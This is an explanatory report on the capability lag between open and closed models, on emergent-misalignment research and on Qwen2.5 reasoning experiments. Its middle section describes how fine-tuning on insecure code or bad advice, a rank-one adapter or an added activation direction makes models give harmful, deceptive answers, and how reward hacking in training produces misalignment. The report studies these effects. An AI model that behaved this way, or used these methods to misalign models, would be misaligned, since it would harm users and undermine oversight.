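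In May 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since the start of the year. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

The words "not significantly" make the measured lag much shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, still behind the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. A model can pass that test while very probably still being behind. If Epoch had instead required the open model to have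 the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

The 8-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Epoch AI compares it to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch separately found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and 8 points take about seven months at that pace. For early 2026, six months seems a better summary of Epoch's data than four.

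The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind. Four months is well inside the October estimate's confidence interval, and Epoch had switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days between the two estimates. By 1 September 2026 the gap had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

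### A clock for every score

Another analysis from 2026 used 17 separate benchmarks, mostly from Epoch's database, without merging them into an index. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. This gave about 110 measurements, each dated to the release of the open model.

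Suppose closed models first pass 40% on a test in January, 45% in March and 50% in June, and an open model that scores 51% comes out in September. It closes gaps of eight, six and three months, and all three count as measurements for September. Raschka's method would record only the three-month gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, closed a gap of about ten months on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind. The authors wanted to know how long the gaps that open models close had lasted. The average length of those gaps tends to be longer than the age of the best closed model matched.

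Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone could read, and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

### Why the lag is longer on private tests

One possible reason is contamination. If a developer does not filter public test questions out of its training data, as may have happened with Qwen2.5, the model can score well by remembering answers. A developer can also inflate a score without any leak by using practice tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out are easy to build. Either would produce the pattern in the 17 benchmarks, and the comparison can't distinguish between them. Neither seems to explain why the gap widened, since it widened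 on private tests too.

Tests of less common skills also show longer lags than Epoch's general index. In September 2026, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Barry reports a similar lag in hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Developers have probably put less effort into furniture photographs than into well-known mathematics tests, though the same can't be said of hacking.

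The private benchmarks also have faults. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI run its semi-private puzzles through closed companies' APIs. If this exposure helped closed models, they crossed some thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the private benchmarks overstate the lag. Private and public benchmarks also differ in subject. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category are private, so the longer lag there could be due to either their privacy or their subject.

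Faulty hosting could also exaggerate the lag on private tests. Owners of these tests often avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers and instead use hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes run a model with subtle errors that lower its scores. Nobody has measured how much of the gap this accounts for. Because the weights are open, the owner of a private test can check directly by running the model on its own computers. Cloutier and colleagues ran open models with the software, hardware and settings in use at each release, but they used well-known benchmarks, so their results don't show how much faulty hosting affects scores on private ones.

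Another problem is that few benchmarks have tested every important model. If the first open model that could have reached a score was never tested, the lag is measured to a later one. For each threshold in the 17-benchmark analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have changed the result, and the authors rejected the measurement if so. They overruled some of these judgements, always to include a measurement. They also acknowledge that the first model to cross a threshold is often lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because benchmarks usually test more of them.

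Epoch's index also lacks scores for some open models. In October 2025 Epoch didn't have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b, and warned that the lag at the time was probably shorter than it looked. The data behind the May 2026 estimate contain no index score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had been out for a month.

Unreleased models make every estimate of the lag too low. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the closely related Mythos in mid-February 2026. Outside researchers see only release dates, so a closed developer may be months further ahead than public comparisons show. Open developers also take time to release a trained model, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. These delays can't explain why public and private tests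 give different estimates, because both use the same release dates.

Benchmarks of either kind may miss part of what users value. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined test. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks. The 17-benchmark analysis speculates that the lag on real tasks is longer than even its private tests show, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

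### Whether open models are catching up

Cloutier and colleagues disagree that the gap has been growing. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, R1 began 12.1 points behind o1 on their combined score, and an updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

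That trend rests on only three points, and it depends on which closed model is taken to start an era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 had started the era, the time open models took to catch up would have fallen by less than a third. The choice of tests also matters. By the paper's score, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, about twice the 4.3 months it took on the benchmarks where R1 matched it on release.

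Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed in June that data from one company, Artificial Analysis, can support opposite conclusions. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, open models' lag behind closed ones had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight-line trend would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 of the company's individual benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

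Raschka happened to publish on 3 December. The lag that day was 93 days, on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

| Open model | Weights public | Closed models reached its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
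| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out. No open model passed it in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. An estimate made just after a strong open release will therefore show a smaller lag than one made just before the next. Single readings like Raschka's have this problem, which Epoch's daily averages avoid.

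The lag shows no steady trend across the releases in the table, and it depends on which open models people are willing to use. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the highest-scoring American open model, trailed closed models by 177 days, about three months more than the leading Chinese open model did. Some government agencies and companies avoid Chinese models, so for them the lag is closer to six months.

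Claude Fable 5.2 was the top closed model that day with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody can yet say how many months those 31 points represent. Using data from METR, which measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, Mozilla estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months. It also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Dborin's straight line is a reason to doubt such forecasts.

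### When frontier performance fits on a gaming card

The best open models are too large to run on a home computer, so their lag behind closed models is a poor measure of what an individual can run privately. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch first calculated how large a model each card could hold with its weights compressed to about 4 bits each. NVIDIA's 32 GB RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, a unit about 7% larger than the gigabyte. A model with 40 billion parameters needs roughly 20 GiB for its weights, 6.6 GiB for about 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GiB for other software. That nearly fills the card, so Epoch set its limit at 40 billion parameters. It set the limit for the older RTX 4090 at 28 billion. By this calculation, QwQ-32B fits on the RTX 4090 only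 with shorter texts.

The limit drops when a reasoning model writes at length. Storing 20,000 tokens takes up 15 GiB, which leaves room on the newer card for about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch then compared the best models under the limit with the best models of any size. The smaller models lagged by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which partly overlaps with those two tests. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

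In LMArena's user votes, small open models lagged the frontier by 12.4 months. Voters ask their own questions, so a developer can't prepare for a fixed set. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and that their real lag may be somewhat longer. However, the small models were catching up in these votes, with ratings rising by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

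Epoch gave the card's price as under $2,500, but it now costs at least twice as much. Epoch's list of its work on open models contains no later estimate for consumer hardware. If the lag of 6 to 12 months still held in December 2026, the best model that runs on a gaming card would be about as capable as a closed model between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5.

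## Emergent misalignment: a safety finding pursued on open weights

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. They found it in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and in an open model specialised for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, looked inside the models for the cause of the misalignment and corrected part of the original result. Some of this work required the models' weights, though an API that allowed fine-tuning was enough for other parts.

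### The insecure-code experiment

The training data was 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this training, a model would sometimes praise Nazis, lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice.

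The team used two controls to find out what caused the change. In one, the model learned from secure code. In the other, it learned from nearly the same insecure code, but the user had requested insecure code for a harmless purpose, such as a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither control produced the effect. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself. It seemed to matter that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

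A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the fairer estimate of how often the effect occurs.

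GPT-4o was one of OpenAI's main commercial models, so the effect could not be a quirk of research models. However, the team could only send OpenAI the training data and prompt the resulting model. The effect was weaker in the Qwen model, but anyone could download that model, repeat the training and examine what had changed inside it.

### Smaller models and a shared direction

In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published two papers that relied on open weights. The first, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the simplest model that showed the effect clearly. In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately make faulty to study the fault. The team trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports instead of insecure code.

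The new data worked much better. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which run on an ordinary laptop.

The team also measured how little of a model has to change. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to one or more weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up each layer. The smallest kind, a rank-one adapter, builds its correction by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the difference is large:

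full matrix: 5,120 × 5,120 ≈ 26.2 million numbers

rank-one correction: 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 numbers

One correction of this kind, to a single matrix, was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Because so few numbers had changed, the team had far less to search through for a cause.

In the second paper, they recorded a model's activations while it gave misaligned answers and while it gave aligned ones, then subtracted the averages:

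direction = average activation for misaligned answers − average activation for aligned answers

The team made an ordinary model misaligned by adding this direction to its activations. Removing the direction from misaligned models, including some trained on other data, made them more aligned. The direction therefore helped to cause the misalignment.

The directions from different datasets were also alike. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of their cosine similarities were above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice seemed to change a model in much the same way.

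### OpenAI's study of GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published their study in the same month. They had a level of access to GPT-4o that outside researchers had only to open models. They wrote bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found that training on each caused more misalignment than training on insecure code.

They also had versions of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. When they fine-tuned that version of GPT-4o on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This is evidence that emergent misalignment is more than the loss of safety training, because this version had no such training.

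Researchers trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding wrong answers without showing the model any examples, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. This second network breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. The team selected 1,000 of the 2.1 million features that had become more active after the bad training. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misaligned, and weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned versions.

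The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. According to OpenAI, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so training on it strengthens the model's imitation of villains, including their other behaviour.

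The team found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared, so a developer could use it as an early warning. Misalignment was also easy to reverse, at least on the team's tests. Further training on 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's misalignment score down to 0.1%.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check GPT-4o's behaviour because OpenAI had let paying developers fine-tune the model since August 2024 (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, and it became more misaligned on all six of their tests. They could not look for the toxic persona, because the API does not return activations. People outside OpenAI also could not train the versions that had no safety training, or read o3-mini's full reasoning,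 in which Wang and colleagues had found mentions of a "bad boy" persona.

Researchers could run the same kind of analysis on open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did so with two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. After training on good advice on the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.5%.

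The features that grew stronger were related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, much as in GPT-4o. Strengthening just one of them in the largest Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning had produced. Randomly chosen features almost never had an effect, but most of the deliberately selected ones did little either. The results were weakest in Llama and Qwen.

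Both groups also found that some features had weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes weakened features that researchers could strengthen to realign misaligned models. In the open models, Vetter and colleagues saw a similar decline in features linked to refusing requests and to the model's identity as an assistant.

This agreement makes OpenAI's general explanation more credible. It does not verify the measurements on GPT-4o, which only OpenAI can repeat.

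Both studies also found that fine-tuning on text written by people did not reliably cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw almost none after training GPT-4o on flawed human-written answers, unless the model had also become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model wrote from the same material did. They report that every dataset known to cause the effect came from a language model. A company that fine-tunes on its own staff's writing may therefore face less risk than the early results suggested.

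### Replications and corrections in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, on twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were more misaligned than the copy both times. When trained on reckless medical advice instead, all twelve were more misaligned. Emergent misalignment is therefore common after training on bad advice, but it is much less general after training on insecure code than the first paper implied.

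The researchers also saved copies of each open model during training. In the models that became misaligned from insecure code, the misalignment appeared late. On average, the last copy that was still aligned had learned 93% of the coding task, so a developer could stop training there and lose little. With medical advice, the misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping in time left too much of the task unlearned.

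OpenAI's API did not provide copies of the model from partway through training, so for GPT-4o the researchers could only make each training step smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding performance.

Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley and Evans, corrected the result of the original paper's second control, in which models trained on insecure code requested for a harmless purpose had looked safe. GPT-4.1 trained on such code gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when questions included a statement that they were for educational purposes, as in the training data, so the harmless framing had hidden some of the misalignment.

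Other remedies failed in the same way. The team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the team told it to answer inside a code template. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the template reached 31.2%. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also passed the standard test but failed with the template. OpenAI's quick repair with 120 examples may have left similar misalignment, since a clean result on ordinary questions cannot rule it out.

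All of these experiments began with data that researchers had deliberately made bad. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that the effect can also arise in the training it uses for its own products, when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks. Nobody else can rerun that training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a version that a team at the UK AI Security Institute built outside Anthropic. The team published its data and the models it saved during training. The evidence was thin in places, and Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about one remedy they had tested.

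### Competing explanations

Nadaf, an independent researcher, found support for the persona explanation in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. These differences followed a small set of directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

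Nadaf then trained the model on bad data while blocking those directions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have stayed aligned because it learned little from the data. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

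Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. In six open models, they used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The closer the question, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

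They also found that Soligo and colleagues' shared direction does not cover insecure code. In Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the directions for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

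Both explanations may be partly right. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts, which would also make it more harmful on questions that resemble its training data. *Follow the Gradient* describes another proposal, that training produces a generally bad character more easily than a fault confined to one subject, and that the general character is more stable.

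In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still called the question open. Each explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody can compare them directly. Testing all the explanations on the same open models could settle much of the question.

### Which steps needed the weights

An API with fine-tuning was enough to discover emergent misalignment, and enough for the most important correction to it. Explaining it took weights.

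| Experiment | Access needed | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model and question it | API with fine-tuning | Betley and colleagues; Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Add cues from the training data to the questions | API with fine-tuning | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Test a model repeatedly during training | Saved copies, which OpenAI's API did not provide | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Confine training to one small correction | Weights | Turner and colleagues |
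| Find internal features and change their strength | Weights | Vetter and colleagues; Wang and colleagues, inside OpenAI |
| Block internal directions during training | Weights | Nadaf |

OpenAI is also closing the API route. Its *Deprecations* states that since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model through the service cannot start. From 6 January 2027, no customer can create a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, and it scheduled o3-mini for removal in October 2026.

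After January, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the original GPT-4o experiment through this service, but they can repeat the Qwen experiment as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

A model with 7 or 14 billion parameters may not behave like a frontier model, and for insecure code this objection is largely correct. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters. Across GPT-4o and their twelve open models, its strength correlated with model size (0.67).

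Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model even reversed the original contrast. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the same code with an educational purpose. With insecure code, tests on small models understate the problem, and someone who had tested only this one might have concluded that Betley and colleagues were wrong.

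Bad advice affects models of every size. Risky financial data raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments, larger models were again affected more, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment. A small model can show that the effect exists, but its misalignment rate should not be applied to a large one. Studies also use different questions and judges, so even two small models from separate studies are hard to compare.

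There is less evidence on whether the internal causes are the same. Vetter and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Nadaf all worked with models of at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI found similar persona features in GPT-4o, which is the best reason to think their findings apply to larger models. But Li and colleagues' results for Olmo show that a direction found with one kind of data can fail with another, even within the same model. The choice of training data may limit these findings as much as model size does.

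The closed models in this research are also ageing. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. GPT-4.1, the newer OpenAI model, dates from April 2025, while the larger Qwen model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, is more recent.

Open weights therefore give outsiders both a reason to raise the objection and a way to test it. Outsiders can develop an explanation on a small model, then check it on an open model that is months behind the frontier. The main obstacle is cost, since fully fine-tuning one of the largest open models takes several servers.

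## Reasoning experiments on Qwen2.5 and the limits of weights alone

Outside researchers often used Qwen2.5, one of the model families in which emergent misalignment was studied, as a starting point for research on reasoning. In 2025 one team turned it into a reasoning model with less than half an hour of training. Another team found that a mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math, improved even when trained with random rewards. A third found signs that the models had memorised many of the test questions. Alibaba has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check this directly.

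### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

After o1 came out, many groups tried to build their own reasoning models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, each with written-out reasoning and an answer.

The researchers began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's closed Gemini models write the reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct. The researchers kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn how to work through a problem rather than learn the answers.

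The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips:

16 chips × 26 minutes ≈ 7 chip-hours

That comes to about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, the price Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use for their own training in *Olmo 3*. The $14 does not include the cost of generating the data or any earlier trial runs.

The team also controlled how long the model reasoned, using a technique it called budget forcing. A reasoning model produces a special marker when it is ready to answer. The team could insert the marker early to cut the reasoning short, or block it and add the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after "Wait" and found three.

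| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | n/a | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | not published | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

On AIME 2024, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's score from 8 out of 30 to 15. Budget forcing, which blocks the marker that ends the model's reasoning, added two more. The resulting model beat o1-preview on AIME and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but was well behind it in science. Blocking the marker more than about six times brought no further gain and sometimes sent the model into loops.

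The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random did much worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on s1, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in Qwen's weights. It does not identify what in the original training produced that ability, and s1 could not have shown that either. Muennighoff and colleagues published their own data, code and weights, but the Qwen model they started from was released without its training data.

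### Gains from random rewards

DeepSeek had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same algorithm on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but replaced the reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 points |
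| An answer that matched a wrong answer key | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

The coin flip is the strangest case. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give a formula for how much a model can learn from a reward that is sometimes wrong:

signal = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of right answers not rewarded

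For a coin flip this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so in theory the model should have drifted without improving. Instead, it made almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced.

Shao and colleagues then tried the same rewards on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards. Models from the Llama 3 family and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 family mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward was informative. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from an experiment in which researchers reversed some of the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

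This cast doubt on other research. Shao and colleagues list ten recent papers on reinforcement learning that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen models. They retested two of the proposed methods, including one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen but often failed on other model families. A researcher who had tested only Qwen could have mistaken a peculiarity of the model for the success of a new method.

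### Code, clipping and weak baselines

Shao and colleagues looked for something Qwen2.5-Math already did that training might amplify. They found that 65% of its answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it used only words. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from questions where it switched from words to code.

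They also tested the explanation without training, by making each answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. But code was only part of the explanation, because when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

Rewards decided by a coin flip could probably amplify behavior because of clipping, which limits how far the algorithm can move a token's probability in one update. The limit is typically 20% above or below the token's earlier probability. If the probability leaves that range, only updates that push it back towards the range still count.

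A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and the algorithm corrects it in both directions. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this token can never rise above its band, so the algorithm only corrects it upward. Over many random updates, text the model was already likely to write becomes more likely.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, performance no longer improved steadily, and instead rose or fell by chance in separate runs. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the main explanation and code as one example of what it can amplify.

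Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from it, and argue that clipping instead makes the model's output less varied, which does not by itself improve the score. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. The QwQ result is weak evidence about other model families because Qwen built QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5. The Llama result is stronger evidence, but it conflicts with the earlier experiments.

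Part of the gain may come from a poor starting prompt rather than better reasoning. If the prompt makes the original model's score too low, almost any training can look successful. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that Shao and colleagues could raise its score significantly by adding meaningless placeholder text. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method should at least beat what the original model can do with a better prompt, such as one that includes a few solved examples.

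### Whether Qwen2.5 had seen the questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models were recalling answers. MATH had been public since 2021, and copies of its problems and solutions were on websites that developers collect training text from. The team gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

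One MATH-500 question asks for how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then solved it, while Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

| Test, given 60% of each question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of question exact | 54.6% | 3.8% |
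| MATH-500: correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| AIME 2024: rest of question exact | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025: rest of question exact | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: rest of question exact | 0% | 0% |

Llama's 3.8% suggests that only a few endings are easy to guess. The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5, so it could not have trained on them, and its apparent ability to complete questions disappeared on both. This is strong evidence that its training data included text from MATH-500. It also makes s1's results harder to interpret. Muennighoff and colleagues had checked their 1,000 examples for overlap with the tests, but could not check the text on which Alibaba had trained Qwen. Contamination would have raised the score both before and after fine-tuning, so it does not by itself explain the improvement, though better recall could explain some of it.

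To get problems that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues next wrote a program to generate arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, using whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps and separately on 700 with ten, keeping 300 of each for testing. Because the answers had long decimals, they gave partial credit for close answers.

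With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding the opposite of the right answer quickly ruined its performance. The team concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorised answers, and that Qwen's greater mathematical skill could not explain them.

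The arithmetic test is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because being new is not the only way long calculations differ from competition problems. According to the team's account of clipping, random rewards do little when the model is unsure of each step, as it was on the ten-step problems. A model with no memorised answers might therefore improve on competition problems but not on long calculations.

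AIME allows a closer comparison because the 2024 and 2025 contests have the same form. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. The AIME 2025 questions were written too late to be in any of the models' training data, and on that contest every reward except the one for correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. One question is worth 3.3 points, so the figures are noisy, but they favour contamination as the explanation.

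Shao and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by reciting an old answer. However, it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories. It may have memorised types of solution as well as some complete answers. The model would already have been likely to write both, and random rewards could amplify either.

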